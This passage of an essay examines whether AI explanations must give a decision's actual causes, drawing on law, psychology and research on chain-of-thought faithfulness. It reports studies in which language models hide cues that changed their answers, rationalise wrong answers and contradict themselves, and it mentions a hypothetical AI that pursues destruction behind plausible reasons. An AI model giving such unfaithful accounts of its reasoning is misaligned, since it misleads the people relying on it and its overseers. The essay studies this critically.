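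But some bad causes leave no visible pattern. In another of their examples, a simple and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system does not guarantee trust, since anyone who understood this one would trust it less. The example also shows why understanding matters. Few patients drive red sports cars, so a check on outcomes would probably miss the effect, and a hospital could persuasively justify each low ranking without mentioning cars.

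Babic and colleagues' account of appeals has a similar difficulty. In a footnote, they accept that evidence of a bribe would be relevant to an appeal court, but call this an extreme exception. The bribe matters even if the court's opinion was well argued, so the quality of the stated reasons can't be all that counts. Some causes disqualify a decision however good the case for it, and racial prejudice is surely another of them. Somebody therefore has to check whether any such cause influenced the decision.

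That check can be much easier than a full explanation. To show that the postcode played no part, the bank needs to rerun applications with different postcodes and different values for anything else that reveals where people live. A justification and this test would give the applicant most of what she has reason to want. Kolářová and Schmude similarly want people to receive both justifications and explanations, and they concede that without the evidence explanations provide, an institution can tune its justifications to satisfy readers while its system discriminates.

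### The person who answers for the decision

Often a system only recommends, and a person decides. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) argues that this person needs to know the system's motivating reasons to be morally responsible for the result. In the paper's example, a personnel manager called Herbert uses a hiring system that gives April, a Black woman, a low rating because of her race and sex. An outside body has accredited the system, so Herbert reasonably trusts it and rejects April.

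Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he cannot know that he is discriminating against her. Philosophers widely hold that people are directly responsible for an act only if they could have known what they were doing. Someone who turns on a light and, because of a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is not to blame for the death. By the same standard, Herbert is not to blame for the discrimination. The developers may not have been able to foresee it either, in which case nobody can answer for the injustice April has suffered.

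A justification would not help Herbert, because a good argument for rejecting April would only make him more confident. But if he learned that the system had relied on her university, her hobbies and her postcode, he might notice that the university was historically Black and the district mostly Black, and look at how the system had rated similar candidates.

Baum and colleagues add a version in which Herbert and the system disagree. He has put April among his top three candidates because of her grades at Yale, her experience and her command of a foreign language, but the system leaves her out. It may have detected that people with this combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs, or it may be biased. Herbert can't tell which, so following the system would be as arbitrary as overruling it. The system is of little use to him whether or not they agree.

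To resolve the disagreement, Herbert needs to know which facts the system relied on, how much weight it gave them, and whether each counted for or against April or cancelled another fact. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. "The system would have recommended April if not for the bribe" may be true, but it leaves open whether the system counted the bribe against her character or merely stopped giving her credit for Yale. Herbert might agree with one of these and not the other.

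The argument is more convincing about hidden bias than about honest disagreement. If employees like April do tend to leave early, that is useful for Herbert to know even if the system never considered it. A list of normative reasons for and against hiring her would therefore help him a good deal, but he could not use it to judge how far to trust the system's recommendation. A record of past successes might help with that, as Baum and colleagues accept, but it is hard to establish whether a company hired the best candidate. They also think that simplified models like LIME's could be a starting point for supplying the system's reasons, so they disagree with Babic, Cohen and Savulescu about what is feasible as well as about what people need.

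### Reasons that courts accept

American law uses both standards. Appeal judges may uphold a lower court's ruling on new grounds, but in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) the Supreme Court held that courts must judge a government agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on when it made the order. The agency's lawyers cannot defend the order later with a better argument. Congress gave the decision to the agency, and a court that upheld it on new grounds might be making a choice that belonged to the agency. The agency can still change its reasons if it decides again. The Securities and Exchange Commission did this, reached the same result on different grounds, and won in 1947.

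The Supreme Court applied the rule in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department had ended DACA, a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. The department said the programme was unlawful. The following year, after courts had questioned this, a new secretary issued a memorandum with further reasons, including policy reasons. The Court refused to consider the new reasons because the department had used them to defend the old decision rather than making a new one. It then found the original reasoning inadequate.

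Here the law conflicts with the claim that a justification loses nothing by coming afterwards. The courts did not have to decide whether the later reasons were good. The rule is partly meant to make officials think before they act, and a justification written later cannot do that. Babic and colleagues themselves value justification partly because it makes people stop and think, though with AI they expect the pause to benefit society rather than the machine.

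*Chenery* requires the reasons an agency gave at the time, which may not be its real ones. The Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal records showed that he had wanted the question long before the Justice Department asked for it, and that his own staff had prompted the request. The Court found that the evidence before Ross could support his decision, but it sent the matter back to his department because the reason he gave seemed "contrived".

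The Court also said that judges should not ordinarily reject an official's stated reason just because the official also had unstated ones. The usual practice is therefore close to the appeal analogy, and strong evidence of pretext is an exception, much like the bribe. But the judges could make that exception only because they had records of how the decision was made. If Ross had relied on an opaque model, there might have been no such records.

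A case about cancelled research grants shows how easily a chatbot can supply reasons to officials who want them. In April 2025 the US government ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, describes how staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, selected them. The Endowment's employees had rated grants by their connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Justin Fox, a DOGE employee, then gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of grants that they had marked as having no connection. Without defining DEI, he asked of each one, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to be under 120 characters and begin with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation.

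ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes and waste programmes in American cities. Its explanation summarised the project and ended with "#DEI" but mentioned nothing related to diversity. Because the verdict came first, the explanation could not have influenced it. Fox testified that he was looking for more grants to move towards termination, and neither he nor his colleague read the applications.

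The judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled that the terminations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The officials openly said that they were targeting DEI, so this was not a straightforward case of pretext, and McMahon found the targeting itself discriminatory. But she relied on emails, spreadsheets and testimony about how the officials chose which grants to cancel, so the actual process was central to the case. The government also argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing and not its own. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument", according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026).

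### Reasons that lenders must give

The loan applicant would have a clearer claim to the actual cause if she lived in the United States. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach the required score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored", and the lender must include every principal factor, even one whose relevance is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car.

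A notice saying "Your debts are too high" would therefore be improper if the postcode had decided the matter, even if the debts would have been a good reason for refusal. But the lender need not state how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or defend its use. The rule on notices requires only a minimal explanation, and no justification. Other rules against discrimination determine whether the lender may use the factor at all.

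The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. Telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be enough. The bank's employee obtained this kind of information by changing the postcode.

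The assessment company had invoked trade secrecy. The Court ruled that the company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much the customer could see. The Court linked her right to information to her rights to express her view and to contest the decision. She would find it hard to contest an assessment without knowing what it had depended on.

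Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, gives people a further right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

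The article does not define the "main elements" of a decision, which could be the factors that produced it or the grounds on which the organisation defends it. A bank could give its grounds by telling the applicant that her debts exceeded its limit, but to give the factors it would have to mention her postcode. Reading "main elements" as the factors fits better with the Court's insistence on what was actually applied, and with the word "explanations".

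## The view that human reasons are made after the fact too

A rule that requires the real factors behind a decision assumes that somebody can find them. That may be as hard with a person as with a machine. A loan officer who dislikes an applicant's address may sincerely believe that he refused her because of her debts. Some psychologists think that most human reasons come after the decision in this way. Some philosophers conclude that it is unfair to reject a machine's reasons for coming after its decision.

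### Reasons as something people make for one another

In *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2019) ask why, if reasoning is such a powerful way of understanding the world, only humans have it and why they are so bad at it. They answer that it evolved because people who cooperate need to justify themselves to one another and to persuade listeners who don't trust them enough to take their word. They don't think its main purpose is to help people work things out alone.

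On this theory, people reach most of their conclusions by intuition. They feel confident in the conclusion but are unaware of the process that produced it. Someone in a restaurant glances at a dish on another table and feels sure she would love it. If a friend asks why, she looks for a reason that supports the conclusion she already has. In *Replies to Critics* (2019), Mercier and Sperber say that the reasons people give generally played no causal part in reaching the answer.

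According to the theory, people are biased and lazy when they produce reasons. They argue for their own side and settle for the first passable argument, because a dissatisfied listener's objections will show them what to improve. They judge other people's reasons more strictly, to avoid being misled, but they can accept a good argument against their own opinion. This last claim is the most disputed. Mercier and Sperber accept that evidence of deep bias against unwelcome arguments would count against their theory, and in an interview with ProSocial World (2018) they claimed only that people judge objectively "not always but often enough".

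Trouche and colleagues (2016) tested the difference between producing arguments and judging them by tricking people into judging their own. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Among those who did not notice, 56 per cent in one experiment and 58 per cent in another rejected the argument they had written. But about half of the participants noticed, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that those who noticed tended to be the better reasoners, so the result may partly reflect inattention among the rest.

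Discussion does not always correct mistakes either. In one well-known puzzle, a man buys a horse for 60 dollars, sells it for 70, buys it back for 80 and sells it for 90. He makes 20 dollars, but many people subtract a "loss" of 10 for the repurchase. Macchi and Bagassi found that people who had made this mistake changed their minds after seeing the correct calculation only if somebody also explained what was wrong with their own. Mercier and Sperber reply that this was not a group discussion. Still, the finding suggests that an objection works best when it addresses the source of an error, and a person who has rationalised her answer cannot tell anyone what that source was.

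The theory suggests a design in which one process decides, another finds reasons, and listeners challenge those reasons. Wick and Thompson's expert system and the Frogger program already had the first two parts. The listeners matter because Mercier and Sperber expect someone who reasons alone to gather support for her mistakes and become more confident in them. The challenges must also be able to change the decision, because if they reach only the program that writes the reasons, the bank will get better defences of the same refusals.

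Mercier and Sperber say that discussion works best in a small group whose members disagree but share an interest in getting the answer right. A bank and an applicant it has refused don't fit that description well, because the applicant knows much less than the bank, and the bank may prefer to keep its decision. Another program, or an employee with the power to reverse the refusal, would be better at challenging the decision.

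The theory does leave one way for reasons to influence decisions. When people have no strong intuition, they tend to choose whatever they can most easily justify, even if another option is better. Mercier and Sperber make the testable prediction that this tendency should grow when people know they will have to answer for their choice, and shrink when something else occupies their minds. If they are right, warning a loan officer that he must justify every refusal may change whom he refuses.

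### A debate between language models

In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, Pecher (2026) tested the theory on language models. Four models, with between 3 billion and 675 billion weights, answered 100 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, such as what happens to swallowed chewing gum. Each model then criticised the other models' answers and revised its own after reading the criticism. Pecher ran the whole four-round debate three times. Because language models tend to agree too readily, Pecher asked the critics to point out mistakes and did not ask whether they agreed.

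The models' scores rose overall and moved closer together. To find out why, Pecher changed one part of the debate at a time:

| Version | What happened to the scores |
|---|---|
| Full debate | Rose overall and converged |
| Irrelevant remarks in place of criticism | Small models got worse, large ones hardly changed |
| Each model revises alone | Stayed nearly constant |
| Models told not to revise | Mostly constant, though one model improved |
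| Four copies of the same model | No improvement at any of three sizes |

This pattern fits the theory, since the improvement needed both real criticism and participants who differed from one another.

Pecher also checked ten of the questions by hand. Over the four rounds, the debaters gave 14 more correct answers out of 160 than the same models did when they revised alone. Pecher puts the gain at 18, but the dissertation's table adds up to 16, and two of those arose before any debate began. The largest model gave seven fewer correct answers in the debate than it did alone. Pecher suggests that it had no stronger critic to learn from, which would explain a lack of improvement but not a loss. It may have abandoned some correct answers after weaker models criticized them.

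Revisions were correct about 90 per cent of the time after criticism that supported the right answer, compared with 53 per cent after criticism that supported a wrong answer. Good criticism may have caused the difference, but question difficulty could also explain it, because on an easy question both the critics and the model they are criticising will usually be right.

In a further test, a fixed panel of eight critics challenged one model at a time. A version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights improved from 51 correct answers out of 100 to 78 in three rounds, while a version with 27 billion improved only from 72 to 74. Pecher treats the later scores as a better measure of a model's ability than the first ones. They may equally measure how readily a model adopts its critics' views, and several of the critics were much larger than the smaller Gemma. In some of the logged debates, a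 mistaken majority won over a model that had been right. In some runs, one model persuaded the whole group that another participant was a version of itself.

These results are suggestive at best, as Pecher acknowledges, because they come from only three repetitions and were not tested for statistical significance. The experiments also measured whether the models' answers were correct, but not whether their arguments described what had produced those answers. A debate about the loan might lead the bank to reverse a bad refusal, or give it a well-tested argument for a good one, without anyone learning that the refusal was based on the postcode.

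### The charge of a double standard

If people also make up their reasons afterwards, critics of AI may be asking machines for something that no human official provides. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make this complaint. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning as follows:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
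2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to demand this.

Zerilli and colleagues support the first premise by pointing to the role of hunches in official decisions. They quote a researcher as saying that a well-dressed young person has a better chance of getting a loan from a human credit checker than someone unshaven and dishevelled, though few credit checkers would give appearance as their reason. Even after long deliberation, people usually defend a decision in a few sentences, naming whichever of three or four factors seems decisive in hindsight.

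Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right for applicants to get an explanation in the everyday language of beliefs and aims. They object only to the demand to inspect a system's inner workings. Zerilli, writing alone, later defended explanations in this everyday language.

### How well people know why they chose

Much of the evidence for the first premise comes from psychology, and the classic source is "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977) by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it had made a difference, virtually everybody said no.

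In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then named examples of various products. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Overall, the word pairs doubled the share of expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. The students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

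Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices, and rely on common ideas about what usually causes such choices. A study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, also from 1977, supports this. Participants read a job applicant's file, rated her, and said how much various details had influenced them, such as her being attractive or having spilled coffee at an interview. Their reports closely resembled the guesses of people who had not read the file and only imagined how these details would influence them. Except in ratings of her intelligence, neither the reports nor the guesses matched the details' actual effects. The participants were much like the network that explained Frogger moves by describing what a human player would have noticed.

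Critics soon questioned how much these experiments prove. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that each participant usually saw only one version of the materials. The researchers could compare groups and detect an effect, but no participant could know what she would have chosen in the other group. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more accurately while working on a task than when somebody asks them for causes afterwards.

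Ben Newell and David Shanks also objected in 2014 that shoppers who examined the stockings from left to right may have preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the last. A shopper who said that the final pair seemed the best would then have correctly reported her reason. The position would explain her choice without being her reason for it, as with Othello's jealousy. This is a good reply about stockings, but it is less helpful to the loan applicant. She would want to know if her address made the officer read her file more harshly, whether or not the address was his reason.

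Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing groups. In 2005 they showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the switches at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even when the count included people who said later that they had suspected something. Their reasons for faces they had rejected were about as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real choices. One man said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen was not wearing any.

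His liking for earrings cannot have made him choose a woman without them. The experiment therefore proves that people can sincerely give fluent reasons for a choice they never made, but not that their reasons for real choices are usually false. The faces were fairly similar, the choice had no consequences, and a participant holding the wrong photograph naturally described what was in front of him. Peters (2022) adds in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that the participants had given no reasons for their original choice, so the experiment could not show whether people abandon reasons they have already stated.

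More recent work is more favourable to people's reports. In research published in 2025, Adam Morris and colleagues studied choices between options that differ in several listed respects. For example, if someone choosing a flat repeatedly accepts an extra 100 pounds a month in rent to save ten minutes of travel, but refuses to pay 150, a researcher can estimate how much weight she gives to rent and travel time. With enough choices, a statistical model can do this for many features at once. Morris and colleagues compared such estimates with what people said about their own choices, and found the reports fairly accurate on average.

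This is better evidence about deliberate comparison than the stocking study provides, because it tests each person's report against that person's choices. It also goes against a 1971 review in which Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that people tend to overstate the weight they give to minor factors. But Morris and colleagues studied features that the participants could see and knew they were supposed to consider. An officer may report accurately how he balances debts against income and still not know that the address affected him.

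The first premise is therefore too general. People seem to know a good deal about the factors they compare deliberately and much less about influences that would not occur to them as reasons. Human officials may well be as opaque about hidden prejudice as Zerilli and colleagues claim. Psychology also cannot establish the other half of the premise, that machines do no worse, because that requires measuring how often machines' stated reasons are right.

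### What equal opacity would prove

Even if the first premise is true, and the officer's account of his refusal is exactly as unreliable as the bank's chat reply, the reply still isn't an explanation, and the applicant has grounds to doubt both. She could remove the double standard by trusting officials less and asking the bank to check their decisions for patterns. The argument from Zerilli and colleagues concerns what people can fairly demand, and leaves open what caused any particular refusal.

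It is also not obviously unfair to demand more from machines, as Babic and Cohen argued in the case of simple formulas. The bank can easily rerun an application through its model but cannot rerun it through an officer, so requiring this check only of machines is hardly a prejudice.

Hill attacks the second premise differently. He argues that what matters is how stable, uniform and safe the hidden process is. People have long experience of each other's hidden motives, which are broadly similar and have changed slowly. AI systems differ from each other in their data and goals, and they change fast. His extreme example is an AI that destroys humanity in pursuit of a badly specified goal while giving plausible reasons for its actions. His more ordinary worry is that AI will discriminate in new ways and hide them better than people do. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh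 also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

Hill's argument is convincing for a new system whose mistakes nobody has studied, but weaker for a scoring model that a bank has used unchanged for years. Such a model treats identical files the same way, which a tired officer may not do. Because the model stays the same, the bank can learn how it behaves, but only if somebody tests it.

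### Living up to a reason

A person who gives a reason also tells others what to expect from her. In Peters's example, a recruiter says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she soon afterwards disregards a lack of experience in someone else, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency rather than just conclude that experience matters to her only sometimes. Peters argues that such pressure, which begins in childhood, leads people to act in line with the reasons they have stated. Human reasons are "regulative" in this sense, and the equal-opacity argument leaves this out.

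He finds support in later choice-blindness experiments. When participants chose between the same two faces again, they tended to pick the one they had first rejected but then given reasons for choosing. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about their answers to political questions, and some then defended the opposite of what they had said. Their changed attitudes lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons. So reasons that did not explain the original choice seem to have helped produce later choices.

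Joel Leibo and colleagues make a similar claim in "A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence" (2024). They compare human decision-making to a language model completing a text. In their account, a person draws on her memories, mostly without explicit reasoning, to work out what someone like her does in a situation like this. A justification she gives afterwards need not have caused the act, but it can stay in her memory and other people's, and so help cause later acts.

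This could make a practical difference to the loan applicant. Suppose the officer refused her because of her address but told her it was because of her debts. If she pays them off and applies again, he may feel bound to approve her. In that case, his false explanation would still have told her how to get the loan. The chat system's explanation has no such effect on the bank's model, which would refuse her again, and the chat system would then give a different reason.

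Peters does not claim that a later commitment changes the cause of an earlier decision, so the officer should still give her an accurate account of the first refusal if he can. Consistency also doesn't make a reason good, since an officer who announces that people from her district are bad payers, and then consistently acts on that, is easier to predict but treats people worse. Peters accepts that professional habits can contain prejudice as well as sound judgement. But he stresses that the quick intuitions of doctors and judges may result from years of training in which others criticised their reasons, and that they may still be influenced by reasons they have forgotten.

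One of Peters's arguments is weak. He infers from the rarity of complaints about inconsistency that people usually act consistently with the reasons they give. Complaints could also be rare because few people see enough decisions to notice inconsistency. A doctor's hospital colleagues may notice when she contradicts herself, but a refused borrower sees only one decision and one letter. Peters says he knew of no study that directly compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions, and he claims only that the human ones are sometimes better.

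Peters's case about machines is strongest for methods such as LIME. LIME's output has no effect on the model it describes, so a false account stays false until a programmer intervenes. Forcing the model to match the account would make it as simple as the account, and the bank would lose any accuracy it had gained from using a complex one. Peters therefore worries that people who hear a machine give reasons will assume, as they would with a doctor, that it will try to act on them, and he wants developers to tell people that it won't.

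A language model is a partial exception, because its stated reason becomes part of the text it continues. If the applicant asks in the same conversation what would happen with lower debts, the earlier reply makes the answer "You would probably be approved" more likely. But the reason will not affect the assessment of the next customer's file unless somebody builds a system that adds it to the model's input.

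### What would make a machine's reasons binding

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom describes what it takes to be bound by one's words. He treats assertion as part of a practice in which speakers have commitments and entitlements. A speaker who makes a claim is committed to it and to whatever follows from it. Her entitlement is her right to make the claim, which others can challenge and she can defend with reasons. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Everyone in the conversation keeps track of who is committed and entitled to what. On Brandom's view, a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees red things makes no claim, because it cannot tell what follows from being red or what would rule it out.

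Suppose the bank says, "We refused you because your debts are more than 40 per cent of your income." On Brandom's account, this commits the bank to refusing other people above 40 per cent, unless there is some relevant difference, and to no longer citing debts against this applicant once hers fall below that level. A chat system whose replies have no such consequences is rather like the parrot. The account concerns what speakers do with their claims, so a machine could perhaps meet much of it without any inner experience.

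The system must store its stated reasons and consult them in later decisions. Dialogue protocols with a commitment store already do this within one conversation, but the bank would need a store that covered all its customers. The reasons must also be specific. A reason like "your overall profile" doesn't commit the bank to anything, because it is compatible with any later decision.

Suppose the system refuses an applicant, giving as its reason that her debts are 45 per cent of her income, and is then about to approve a man from a richer district whose debts are 48 per cent of his. A checking program detects the conflict. The system can refuse him too, withdraw its reason and reopen her case, or point out a difference, such as his ten years in the same job. If it cites the difference, it is then bound to approve others with similar debts and equally long service. Without that requirement,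 it could invent an exception whenever it needed one. Somebody should still review the exceptions, because if nearly all of them benefit people from rich districts, the postcode may be the real cause.

A machine can be sanctioned for breaking its stated commitments even though it may not want to be trusted, which is part of why people keep their word. The sanction need not hurt. Brandom points out that it can consist of losing a status, as when someone who breaks promises loses the standing to have new ones accepted. A bank could withdraw a system's permission to refuse applicants without human review if it broke its commitments too often. Engineers could also penalise breaches in training. The bank might prefer not to look for breaches, so a regulator or court would need access to the record and the power to reopen decisions. The penalties would also have to cover vague reasons, or the system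 would soon give only vague ones.

If a stored reason can block decisions that conflict with it, the reason helps produce later decisions, and the system is no longer merely rationalising when it cites that reason for them. Peters's objection about accuracy applies to some extent, because each commitment restricts the model. But a limit on debts constrains only the cases it covers, and the bank can still use a complex model for the rest. If the limit makes predictions worse, the bank can withdraw it openly and for everyone. Without a check against stored reasons, a language model can state a principle in one answer and break it in the next.

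## Whether models' stated reasons match their behaviour

Researchers don't need to look inside a language model to find out whether it breaks the principles it states. They can change a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model's stated reasons account for the difference. The bank's employee used the same approach when she reran the loan application with a different postcode.

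### Planting a cue

The best-known method is the hint test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models often chose the option in that position on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their chains of thought never mentioned the pattern, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Even when the pattern led the models to a wrong option, they wrote detailed arguments for that option.

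In 2025 Chen and colleagues ran hint tests on two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. They used six kinds of cue, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in only 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. In their own tests, James Chua and Owain Evans found rates of 59 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. Training a model to reason at length therefore seems to make it more likely to acknowledge cues, but the rate for a single model can vary a good deal between studies.

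Young repeated Chen's test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, some released in early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions once without a cue and once with each of the six cues, for a total of 41,832 runs. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The share of those runs in which the model acknowledged the cue ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Models acknowledged a user's suggestion 53.9 per cent of the time, but acknowledged a cue that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer only 35.5 per cent of the time.

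These rates are inexact because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a cue. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

A keyword search found references to the cue in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the cue's influence and suppress it in their answers. A keyword search can't establish this, because a model may mention the professor's opinion without treating it as a reason, and a short answer leaves out most of what a long chain of thought contains. The gap would still matter to the loan applicant, who would normally see only the answer.

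For critics who think that only the actual cause explains a decision, failing a hint test is strong evidence against a model's account, because the model has left out a known cause of its answer. Passing is weaker evidence for the account because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a model could mention every planted cue and still omit other causes or include steps that had no effect on the answer. They also estimate that many researchers overlook such problems. With the help of a language model, they classified 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that 217 used methods or safety arguments that would fail if the chains were unfaithful. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers.

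### Asking the question in reverse

A planted cue is artificial, and models might give truer reasons when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues therefore used pairs of ordinary questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". They removed ambiguous pairs, so that giving the same answer to both questions would be a contradiction. Fifteen models answered each question ten times, across 4,834 pairs about subjects such as film release dates and the locations of places.

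One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the river was south of the salt flat, it wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered no. When they asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it left this out, wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no, which was incorrect. In 200 runs of each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

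Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one version than on the other. The mistaken answer, yes or no, also had to be the one the model favoured across similar questions. By this standard, 13.49 per cent of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The lowest rate was 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

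In Chen's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated reasons left out three-quarters of the cues that influenced its answers. This is compatible with the results from Arcuschin and colleagues, because reversing a question exposes a hidden influence only if it is strong enough to make the model contradict itself. Their lowest rates of contradiction are also hard to interpret, since they estimate that about 2 per cent of their question pairs are still ambiguous.

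Some of the contradictions may arise because rewording a question changes which facts a model recalls. If it recalls the wrong release date for a film and reasons from that, its account may be wrong about the film but still describe its reasoning accurately. For the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved a change in the stated facts but not in the style of argument, which would fit this explanation. In about 18 per cent, the model used the same facts but argued differently, which a difference in recall cannot explain. The researchers also found signs inside the models of a leaning towards yes or no before the reasoning began.

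This resembles how people reason in Mercier and Sperber's theory, where they reach a conclusion by intuition and then look for arguments. The resemblance gives some support to the claim that machines and people rationalise in similar ways.

### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

Hint tests and reversed questions both look for cases where a model's stated reasons don't match its behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests will find fewer of these cases as models improve, because better models resist cues and make fewer mistakes. (Cues still changed the answer in more than a quarter of Young's runs that contained one.) They propose measuring how much a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions, since a faithful explanation should make those answers easier to predict.

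The test has five steps:

1. A model judges a case, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same data.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees both cases and the answer to the first, and predicts the answer to the second.
4. The predictor makes another prediction with the explanation in front of it.
5. The researchers compare both predictions with the answer that the first model actually gives.

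They repeat this for many cases and calculate

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

The denominator is the most that accuracy could have improved. If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so they remove 30 per cent of the predictor's errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives a gain of 0.03/0.10 = 0.30. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they made predictions worse.

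Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven sets of data. Three sets were medical. The others concerned people's incomes, employees who might leave their jobs, bank customers who might open a deposit account, and dilemmas for self-driving cars. In all but the dilemmas, the second case was a real record that differed from the first in one or two features. Five models served as predictors. Results for some of the 18 models were as follows:

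| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Cases where all five predictors were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

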